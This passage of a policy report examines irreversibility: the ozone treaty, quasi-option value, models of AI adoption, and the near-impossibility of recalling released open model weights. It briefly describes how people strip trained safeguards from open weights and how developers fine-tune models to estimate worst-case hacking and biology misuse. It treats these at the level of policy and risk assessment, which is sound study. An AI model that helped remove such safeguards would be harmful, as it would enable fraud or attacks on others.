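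Measurable targets helped phase out both CFCs and lead. Governments could count the tonnes of CFCs that each country made, and scientists could check the result by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they noticed that one banned CFC was declining more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China, where emissions then fell sharply. Blood tests similarly showed whether limits on lead were working. Asbestos rules can't be checked as quickly, because their effect on deaths appears only decades later.

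The timetable let factories replace equipment as it wore out, which reduced the kind of sunk costs described in the factory example above. The Protocol's first target was too weak to save the ozone layer, but its members met regularly and tightened it as the evidence and the substitutes improved. These small steps produced sweeping change within a decade, which is probably the best answer to the worry Genus and Stirling raised that small steps cannot do so.

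Developing countries had done little to cause ozone depletion and had good reason to refuse an expensive solution. The Montreal Protocol gave them extra time, and from 1991 richer members paid into a fund that covered developing countries' additional costs, starting with up to $240 million over three years. China and India joined soon afterwards. It is hard to say how much each of these measures contributed, because the treaty used them all at once, and because the American phase-out of leaded petrol succeeded without compensating Ethyl, which made the lead additive.

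Exemptions made the CFC ban tolerable for uses that had no substitute yet. The main one was for asthma inhalers, which patients needed while chemists looked for a new propellant. Governments had to apply repeatedly and justify the quantities, and the exemptions ended as CFC-free inhalers became available.

The treaty also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, which factories convert into other substances. The exemption had no expiry date and rested on the assumption that only 0.5% of the material would leak and that production would decline. Instead, use of these feedstocks grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and Reimann and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6%. If leakage continues at that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would. Susan Solomon, one of the chemists who explained the ozone hole,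 told MIT that feedstocks were "a bug in the system". The treaty's members can still fix this through the procedure they used to tighten the original target.

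## How much caution does irreversibility justify before harms are known?

The corrections described so far began after someone had noticed harm or had good reason to expect it. Before then, people can still choose whether to adopt a technology now or wait. Economists have a standard argument that waiting has value when adoption can't be undone and more information is coming. That value depends heavily on how the information arrives. If people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, the best choice can change from waiting to adopting, even when the technology and the odds of harm are the same.

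### Quasi-option value

The argument dates from two papers about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered development that permanently destroys a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners usually replaced each uncertain future value with its average and compared the totals. This undervalues the forest because it ignores that planners who wait can use new information to decide whether to build, an option they lose once they have built.

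Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give a two-period version that carries over to technology. Suppose a society can adopt a technology now or in the second period, and that doing without it is worth zero. The formula needs four symbols:

- *B*₁ is the net benefit in the first period of adopting now.
- *B*₂(*θ*) is the net benefit of having the technology in the second period. It depends on *θ*, a fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether the technology is harmful.
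- E[ ] is the average over the possible values of *θ*, weighted by their probabilities.
- max{ } is the largest of the values in the brackets.

If adoption is irreversible, the choices are worth:

adopting now = *B*₁ + E[*B*₂(*θ*)]

waiting without learning = max{0, E[*B*₂(*θ*)]}

waiting and learning *θ* = E[max{0, *B*₂(*θ*)}]

Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two:

quasi-option value = E[max{0, *B*₂(*θ*)}] − max{0, E[*B*₂(*θ*)]}

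Quasi-option value is never negative, because a planner who learns *θ* can pick the better action in each case instead of a single action for the average case. Fisher and Hanemann treat this value as a tax that a planner who ignores future information should add to the price of going ahead.

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive, because it gives up *B*₁. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to correct an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net gain from waiting. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) illustrates the difference with a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now and will sell for either 100 or 300 from next year on, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now is worth 600, building next year regardless of the price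 is worth 545, and waiting to see the price before deciding is worth 773. The quasi-option value is about 227, but the investor gains only 173 by waiting rather than building now.

### A worked example

Suppose a technology yields 20 now and later proves good, with probability 0.7, or bad, with probability 0.3. The good outcome is worth 100. The bad outcome is a loss of 320 if nobody can remove the technology and 30 if people can. The loss of 30 includes both the cost of removal and the harm done before then.

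Adopting the irreversible version now is worth 20 + 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 320 = −6. The reversible version is worth 20 + 70 − 9 = 81. If a society can learn the truth without using the technology, it can wait and adopt only in the good case, so waiting is worth 70. If it can learn the truth only through use, it learns nothing by waiting. Adopting the irreversible version later would then be worth 70 − 96 = −26, so the society never adopts it and gets 0.

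| | Adopt now | Wait, and the truth emerges anyway | Wait, but only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | −6 | 70 | 0 |
| Reversible | 81 | 70 | 61 |

*The 61 comes from adopting the reversible version later without knowing whether it is harmful.*

The quasi-option value is 70 for the irreversible version and 9 for the reversible one. Both values are positive, but the society should still adopt the reversible version now.

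Waiting with free learning becomes better than adopting at some loss between 30 and 320. Call the loss in the bad case *R*. Adopting now is worth 20 + 70 − 0.3*R* and waiting is worth 70, so they are equal when 0.3*R* = 20, or *R* is about 67. The 70 cancels out because a society that waits gives up only the 20 and still gets the later benefit if the technology turns out well. The size of that benefit therefore doesn't affect the timing, provided that waiting does not reduce it. If delay cut it from 100 to 80, the break-even loss would rise to about 113.

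If people can learn the truth only by using the technology, adopting is better as long as *R* is below 300. For losses between 67 and 300, the right decision depends on how people learn.

The same calculation gives thresholds for the probability of harm. With a loss of 320, if we can learn whether the technology is harmful without using it, waiting is better once the chance of harm exceeds 20 ÷ 320, or about 6%. If we can learn this only by using it, adopting is better until that chance reaches about 29%.

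### Can expecting to learn more justify less caution?

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the tendency to keep more options open when more information is coming. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) showed that this effect always holds for an all-or-nothing choice like the one above, but can fail when people choose how much to do.

Let *x* be the amount of a technology that a society adopts now, and let *π* be the probabilities it will assign to the possible outcomes after the next piece of news. Let *J*(*x*, *π*) be the best expected payoff it can then achieve, and let *J*ₓ be the amount that a little more adoption now adds to that payoff. Epstein proved that the prospect of better information lowers the best *x* if *J*ₓ is concave in *π* and raises the best *x* if *J*ₓ is convex. If *J*ₓ is neither, the effect can go either way.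 Roughly, *J*ₓ is concave if extra adoption is worth less, on average, when the news will be clearly good or clearly bad than when it will leave people unsure.

In one of Epstein's exceptions, a person divides a fixed sum among three periods without yet knowing what later savings will earn. Spending is irreversible, so the cautious course is to save. Expecting to learn the rate of return before the second decision gives the person a reason to save more, so as to have money to invest if the return is good. But better information also makes the future more comfortable, which is a reason to spend more now. The result depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. Better information increases saving if this measure is below 1, reduces it if the measure is above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1. By analogy, a society that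 expects to understand a technology's harms soon might use more of it now because it expects to cope better later.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such exceptions are rare. They correctly point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may still hold where the condition fails. Their claim that the genuine exceptions are probably unimportant in practice is a judgement about which models resemble real decisions. The exceptions do not support approving an irreversible technology outright, but they could affect how widely it should be used.

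### The sunk costs of precaution

Precautions can be irreversible too. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives the example of a government that can stop a pollutant by spending $2 billion it will never get back. The pollution does $20 of damage per ton each year, but within ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30. By an ordinary calculation, the benefit of acting now is $2.5 billion, so the government should act. But waiting ten years would let it avoid the expense if the damage turns out to be low. The expected saving from delay is $1.33 billion and the expected extra damage is $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million.

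This conclusion depends on Pindyck's assumption that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1% does, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million.

More uncertainty does not always favour precaution. When Pindyck widens the range of possible damage to $0–$40 but keeps the average the same, waiting becomes much more attractive, because the government would regret the expense more if the pollution proved harmless. But Saphores and Carr, who model uncertainty about the environment, find that people should cut emissions immediately when that uncertainty is large enough.

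Delaying a technology can also do lasting harm. The mistaken withdrawal of the nausea drug Bendectin kept it from American women for 30 years. In the worked example, waiting is worth 70 only if the technology is still available later. If a temporary ban has a one-in-four chance of becoming permanent, waiting is worth 52.5, and the break-even loss rises from 67 to 125.

### What counts as irreversible?

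In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2010) observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time passes. He separates two more useful meanings. One concerns flexibility and leads to option value. The other concerns losses that are different in kind from anything that might replace them.

For the first meaning, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. In the worked example, the premium is the 20 that a society gives up by waiting.

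The second meaning is harder to express in a formula. Setting the loss at 320 assumes that a large enough benefit elsewhere would make up for it. That assumption is reasonable for money spent on the wrong machines, but many people would reject it for an extinct species.

Even in the first sense, reversibility is a matter of degree. The loss *R* includes the cost of stopping new use, the cost of retrieving what is already in use, and any harm that remains afterwards. Doctors could stop giving diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women overnight, but *R* was still large because some of the daughters already exposed later developed cancer. An off switch lowers *R* only for harms that end when the technology is switched off.

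### Should a faster-improving technology spread more slowly?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"). If it does, the sectors using it suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming.

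Their illustration assumes a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology then cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. With these figures, the best policy takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. By their formula for updating beliefs, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% chance to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%.

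Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster should take longer to spread. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. The other is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster improvement justifies faster, though still gradual, adoption.

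The long delays depend heavily on the assumption that a sector that can't switch back suffers forever. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows at 3.8% has a present value of 500 at a 4% discount rate. A remedy after 20 years would reduce that to about 20. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for regulation depends less on these numbers. Firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and the most dangerous sectors may even adopt it first. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector's use according to the expected damage to others, or barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a disaster has become unlikely. Guerreiro, Rebelo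 and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also conclude that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle the risks well.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) adds a reason why reversal might become harder over time. In its model, people who rely on AI gradually lose the ability to work out unfamiliar problems themselves. Users value that ability less than society does, so they adopt more AI than is best for society, although moderate use can benefit both. These results depend on the model's assumption that AI use erodes the ability.

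### When only use reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors adopt the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harm only through use. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

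Suppose that adoption brings a benefit *b* of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage *d* of 3. The planner counts second-period results at a fraction *δ* = 0.9 of their value. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below *b*/*d*, or 33%. With learning by doing and reversible adoption, the limit rises to (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*), or about 49%, because the first period reveals the truth and the planner can then stop. (The January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoff from which Gans derives the limit gives a plus.)

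If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by doing leads optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30% does best to start with about 59% of the economy, rather than all of it as they would if there were nothing to learn. A planner who puts the chance at 35% does best to start with about 46%, rather than none. The journal version, Gans (2025), keeps the conclusion that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

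Gans's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, considers harms such as misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers. A laboratory may miss these harms because they depend on how people adapt. For example, students might stop trying once a chatbot can write their essays, or they might learn more by using it as a personal tutor.

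Economists raised this objection against Arrow and Fisher in 1984, before it was applied to AI. Fisher and Hanemann accepted that if only development reveals its consequences, the case for some development is stronger. But they asked whether development is the only way to learn, and how much of it learning requires. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil, but botanists can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting it down.

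The amount of use needed to reveal a harm matters most, and Gans assumes that a lot is needed. Under this assumption, a trial covering 5% of the economy has only a 5% chance of revealing a harm. In the worked example, a 5% trial of the irreversible technology would yield 1 now and lose 16 in the bad case. If the trial were certain to reveal the truth, it would be worth 1 + 70 − 0.3 × 16, or about 66, which is almost as good as free learning. It is worth running only if it has at least a 27% chance of revealing the harm, so the 5% chance implied by Gans's assumption is too low.

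Small trials detect injuries to individuals far better than Gans assumes. If a product injures one user in 5,000, a trial with 15,000 users has a 95% chance of including at least one injury, though somebody still has to recognise it. Adding millions more users provides little further evidence about whether the harm exists. Trials of a few thousand patients, rather than use by millions, revealed rofecoxib's harm. Delayed harms, such as the diethylstilbestrol cancers, don't appear sooner when there are more users, so the best way to find them is to start early with a few users and wait.

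Gans's argument is stronger for effects that appear only when most people use a technology, such as a change in how whole school systems teach. But these effects are probably also among the hardest to reverse.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can deploy AI, run a pilot or wait. A pilot costs little and, unlike waiting, lets the company learn how to use AI in its own organisation. The company is uncertain about how fast AI will improve, not about whether it is harmful, so the model applies only partly to technologies whose harms are unknown. But its warning about a series of decisions also applies to society. Such a series contains a real option only if the decision-maker can credibly refuse later and the possible losses are limited. If a trial's sponsors would expand it whatever the results, it doesn't provide an option.

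### Which of these quantities can anyone measure?

Few people have estimated quasi-option value for real decisions, and their results vary widely. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

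The benefit lost by waiting is the easiest quantity to measure for uses that already exist, because researchers can compare workers who have an AI tool with similar workers who don't. The benefits of uses that nobody has tried are harder to measure.

Engineers and regulators can estimate part of the burden of reversing a technology in advance. They can measure how long a shutdown takes, count the copies in circulation and work out what a substitute would cost. They cannot estimate the lasting harm until they know what it is, and that harm was most of the burden for diethylstilbestrol and asbestos.

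Past delays, such as those before doctors reported harmful drug reactions, give a rough idea of how quickly people learn about harms. Researchers can also calculate how likely a trial of a given size is to reveal a harm they know to look for.

Nobody can measure the probability of harm for a technology without close precedents. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling an answer from a survey of experts, which records opinions rather than how often such technologies go wrong. Planners can partly avoid the problem by working out how high the probability would have to be to change the decision. In the worked example, they should wait if the truth will emerge anyway and adopt if only use will reveal it, whether they put the chance of harm at 10% or 25%.

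The argument still requires a list of possible outcomes, which Collingridge said decision-makers do not have. The OECD answers that the argument applies even when the probabilities are unknown, because waiting may reveal those as well. But it concedes that delay has no benefit if nothing can reduce the ignorance. For example, a planner in 1908 who postponed the motor car for ten years without studying exhaust fumes would have known little more about smog by 1918.

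## Can released model weights be recalled?

No developer has recovered every copy of a widely downloaded AI model, and probably none could. A developer can remove the file from its own page, and most users eventually move to newer models, but anyone who kept a copy can keep running and sharing it. Developers therefore have to correct most mistakes before they publish the weights.

### How a model spreads

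A company releases an open-weight model by putting its weights online as files, usually on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models. The site had more than three million models by December 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some developers ask users to accept a licence before downloading, but anyone can download many of the files without doing so.

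Users modify released weights and publish the results. They compress a model by rounding its weights, for example from 16 bits to 4, which cuts its size to a quarter and reduces its quality somewhat. They fine-tune it by training it a little further on their own examples. They also merge models, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights of two fine-tuned versions, to get one model with some of the abilities of both.

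A model can go through several of these steps, at different companies. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the output of its own DeepSeek-R1. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 24.7 million downloads of the result. If Alibaba withdrew the Qwen model, DeepSeek's version would still be available. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face were of models at least two such steps away from an original.

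Qwen is now the most copied family of language models. Lambert and Brand put its downloads from Hugging Face at 942 million by March 2026, including 154 million in February. Alibaba's own figure is much higher, at more than three billion downloads across more than 460 models in the six months to August (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Lambert and Brand track only selected language models on one site, which presumably explains much of the difference.

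The counts of derivatives differ too. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that found 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more appearing each day. 凤凰网 reports over 170,000 by the end of November, which is roughly what that rate would produce. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Hugging Face relies on uploaders to name a model's parent, so its count misses derivatives uploaded without that information.

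Download counts don't show how many copies of a model exist. Hugging Face counts a download whenever somebody requests a model's files, so a testing system that fetches the same model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand servers adds one. Without knowing the number of copies, nobody could calculate a model recall's completion rate.

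### Attempts to take models back

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a torrent of them on the forum 4chan. People who download a torrent also supply the file to others, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that carried copies or links. Within two weeks of the leak a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. *ABLE* (2026), a study that maps how language models are related, still lists 4,983 downloads for a copy of the smallest LLaMA that a private user had uploaded to Hugging Face.

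Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers published in April 2024 and removed about a day later. They said they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. The licence let anyone redistribute the model, so users who already had the files could legally put them back online, and some did. Commercial services continued to offer the largest version.

In August 2024, the AI company Runway deleted the main page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, without saying why. Researchers at Stanford had earlier found images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset used to train the model, and had recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where feasible, unless those models had added protections. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's page broke until their developers pointed them to another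 copy. Volunteers soon put an identical copy on Hugging Face under almost the same name.

A similar thing happened with VibeVoice, a model that generates long conversations in realistic voices. Microsoft published it in August 2025. In September the company removed the code and the largest version of the model because people had used them in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Users had already copied both, and a group of volunteers has maintained the copies since.

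That November, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed the model from AI Studio, a website where people try out its models, but left the weights online and did not try to retrieve them. Lambert and Brand counted 36.5 million downloads of one small version of Gemma 3 by the following May.

These are all well-known models, and most releases would be easier to recall. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an analysis of Hugging Face's August report, 85.6% of the models on the site have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. A developer who deletes such a model in its first week may well delete the last public copy. But a dangerous model is likely to be capable, and people copy capable models within hours.

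### Why the copies stay

The developer can partly achieve the first level of reversal, stopping new use. It can delete its page for the model, ask other websites to delete theirs, and publish a better version. These steps deter people who would not bother to look for a copy and give companies that care about licences a reason to avoid the withdrawn model.

The biggest difference between released weights and the products in earlier sections is how hard the weights are to retrieve. Owners scrap old cars, patients use up their tablets, and most of the farmers who might have spread StarLink maize bought fresh seed every year. A file doesn't wear out, its copies are as good as the original, and no register lists who has them. The model can run on a computer with no internet connection, so its developer cannot send it an update as Tesla did with its cars. The developer also cannot see what people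 do with the model, as CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, notes in comparing open models with hosted ones. Releasing a corrected version doesn't fix models derived from the original, because each was made from the old weights and its maker would have to start again from the new ones.

Recall would also have to be almost perfect, since one surviving copy is enough to start distribution again. Suppose 1,000 people have a model and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that all of them delete it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If each has a 99.9% chance, the chance that all of them do is still only 37%. Consumer recalls fall well short of both rates, and the people who refuse would include those who want the model for something harmful.

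Undoing the effects of a released model is no harder in principle than undoing those of other technologies, and the difficulty depends on the harm. But copies of the model can keep causing new harm after the developer withdraws it, for as long as anyone runs them. When Grünenthal stopped selling thalidomide, by contrast, new injuries soon fell to almost nothing.

### Do old models die out?

Most users abandon old models quickly. The best evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to many different models. Lambert and Brand report monthly figures for the ten open models used most on OpenRouter. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4% of the text that the top ten processed. By August, no Llama model was in the top ten, though some people may have gone on using them. A model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of the top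 ten's traffic by January 2026. Customers can change models by editing a line of text, and like patients who stopped taking rofecoxib, they have plenty of substitutes.

Downloads have been much more persistent. Llama models had already dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten by September 2025, but their total downloads rose from 324 million that month to 476 million in March 2026. Some of that growth may be an artefact, because Lambert and Brand removed abnormal spikes only from the older data. But developers were still building on Llama, which was the base model for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, down from a peak of 44% in August 2024. *ABLE* lists 17,901 downloads of WizardLM-70B, a 2023 model from the team that later made WizardLM-2.

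Disuse reduces some harms more than others. If a model gives ordinary users bad medical advice, the harm shrinks as they move to something better, much as lead emissions fell when drivers scrapped their old cars. Deliberate misuse need not fall with overall use. Suppose a million people use a model and ten of them use it for fraud. If 99% of the others switch to a newer model and the ten do not, the amount of fraud stays the same even though use has fallen by about 99%.

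Fraudsters, like other users, will probably switch to a newer model if it serves them as well. They have a reason to keep the old one only if its successors are harder to misuse. Fraudsters are therefore least likely to abandon an old model when developers have made newer ones safer, which is also when removing the old one would do the most good. Even a model that nobody currently runs remains available to anyone who wants it, as the faulty versions of Log4j do.

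### How much does one more model add?

Defenders of open release often argue that regulators should consider only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, books and existing software. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most did not measure marginal risk, so they could not show that open models had made things worse. The criticism was fair, but it left the size of the risk unknown.

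OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming that someone else would do so after release. The resulting model was weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3, and at most slightly better in biology than open models already available. OpenAI treated this as support for releasing the models.

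The irreversibility of releasing a model's weights should be judged against other open models. A hosted model of equal ability adds to what people can do today, but its provider can monitor it for misuse and withdraw it. If an equally capable open model is already available, releasing another set of weights makes the situation only a little harder to reverse.

Yet a series of models can each pass a test of this kind while adding up to a large increase in capability. Suppose that regulators accept any open model that scores no more than six percentage points above the best existing one on a test of hacking. Eight releases could then raise the score from 33% to 81%, with every model passing. Leading open models match the scores of the best closed ones two to five months later, according to the Hugging Face figures that 凤凰网 reports, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the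 gap at about four months. Regulators therefore have only a few months to learn from a closed model before an open equivalent appears.

### Hosts and chips

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Because a model needs a computer to run on, the obvious candidates are the companies that run models for others and the supply of specialised chips. How much control these give depends on the size of the model, because all of its weights normally have to fit in memory.

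| Model | Parameters (numbers in the model) | Memory at 16 bits each | Memory at 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |
| Largest Chinese open model, January to July 2026 | 2,780 billion | 5,560 GB | 1,390 GB |

*The memory is for the weights alone. Running a model takes somewhat more.*

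A phone can hold the smallest of these and an ordinary laptop the second. The largest, even at 4 bits, would fill the memory of 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals own such equipment. Most would rent it or pay a company that already runs the model, and a government can require such companies to check their customers or stop offering a model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also says that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act.

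Small models escape this kind of control, and they account for most downloads. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters have had 83% of downloads and those with over 100 billion have had 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. These figures somewhat overstate how much the gap in control matters, because many small models are simple tools such as text classifiers, and the most dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models.

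Capabilities that first require a large model later appear in smaller ones. In April 2025 Alibaba said that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters could rival one with 72 billion that it had released seven months earlier. At 4 bits per parameter, that reduces the size of the weights from 36 gigabytes to 2. Controlling chips and hosts after a release therefore only delays the spread of a model's capabilities, perhaps for less time than the size of today's largest models suggests.

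Websites that distribute models are another chokepoint. On Hugging Face, 1.5% of the models account for 99.2% of downloads, so the company could cut off most of the supply of a model family by removing a modest number of pages. This would stop most casual users, but determined users could still get the model from other websites, such as China's ModelScope, or from one another.

### The value of a model that nobody can withdraw

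Withdrawing a product can be a mistake, as it was with the nausea drug Bendectin, and it can happen abruptly. Khawam recounts that in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to disable its hosted model Fable 5 for every customer worldwide. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers cannot lose access this way.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter, argues that companies using open weights avoid being locked into one provider and keep what they have built if the provider raises its prices or closes. Mozilla gives examples where renting access to a model would hardly be possible, such as East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. The benefit is real, though both organizations have reasons to promote open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Mozilla has campaigned for open software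 for decades.

Surviving copies are also useful to science. Researchers who keep a withdrawn model can repeat experiments that relied on it and check whether the claims against it were true. Canada's continued use of Bendectin allowed the same kind of check on the claims against that drug. When a provider retires a hosted model, outsiders can no longer do either.

Users cannot have this security unless people who misuse the model have it too. A hospital with its own copy can keep using the model even if a foreign government orders it withdrawn, but a fraudster with a copy can also keep using it after the developer regrets the release. Whether this trade-off is good depends on what the model can do. It is excellent for a cassava classifier, but it may be very poor for a model that could help an amateur break into a power company's network.

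### Correction before release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that once people have a model's weights, they can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Some developers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place.

The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling the number of tasks it failed. But its predecessor had scored 33%, so Kimi K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of the improvement. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what the missing documents would have taught it.

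Filtering may work better when the danger comes from specific facts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving documents on dangerous biology out of the training data for some of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the training computation, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. Earlier methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it, had failed far sooner. However, the filtered models could still use the information when the researchers included it in the prompt, so a user with a good search tool could restore some of the missing ability.

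Both efforts required the developer to know what to remove, so the information premise of the Collingridge dilemma applies to them. Filtering only addresses harms that somebody has foreseen, such as cyberattacks. A developer can look for unforeseen harms while correction is still possible by offering a model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Moonshot did so, but only briefly. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the publication of the weights to 4 November, twelve days after the launch. That might be long enough to reveal a glaring fault, but confirming the harm from rofecoxib took four years and a second trial.

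### The policy dispute of 2026

In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese companies that release open-weight models. A year earlier the Commerce Department had considered putting several of them on its Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) describes both plans and the reaction to them. Nvidia's letter defending open weights had more than 230 other signatories, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September.

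A ban of this kind would have stopped law-abiding American companies from using Qwen and Kimi, but criminals would have kept their copies. It might have slowed the spread of later models by reducing the market for them, though Chinese developers have many customers elsewhere. American developers have also become less important as suppliers. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026, 70% of new derivatives on Hugging Face came from Chinese models. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that shutting down open-weight work in the United States would push still more users towards Chinese models. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it relied on Chinese open models.

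Anthropic, which does not release its weights, also opposed blanket bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked instead for controls on advanced chips, measures against distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one), and safety tests of every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Anthropic would gain from the first two, because it competes with cheap open models and has accused foreign developers of distilling its models. The third is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because it would apply to Anthropic as well. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes much the same position from outside the industry. It calls bans a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt open models from a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. Özcan and colleagues propose several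 degrees of access instead of a choice between open and closed.

A compulsory test amounts to a licence if developers may not publish without passing it. This raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where courts are very suspicious of laws that require the government's permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system anyway. Such protections usually include short deadlines and quick review by a judge. They would make it harder for officials to block a model by delaying, but would also limit the time for finding subtle faults.

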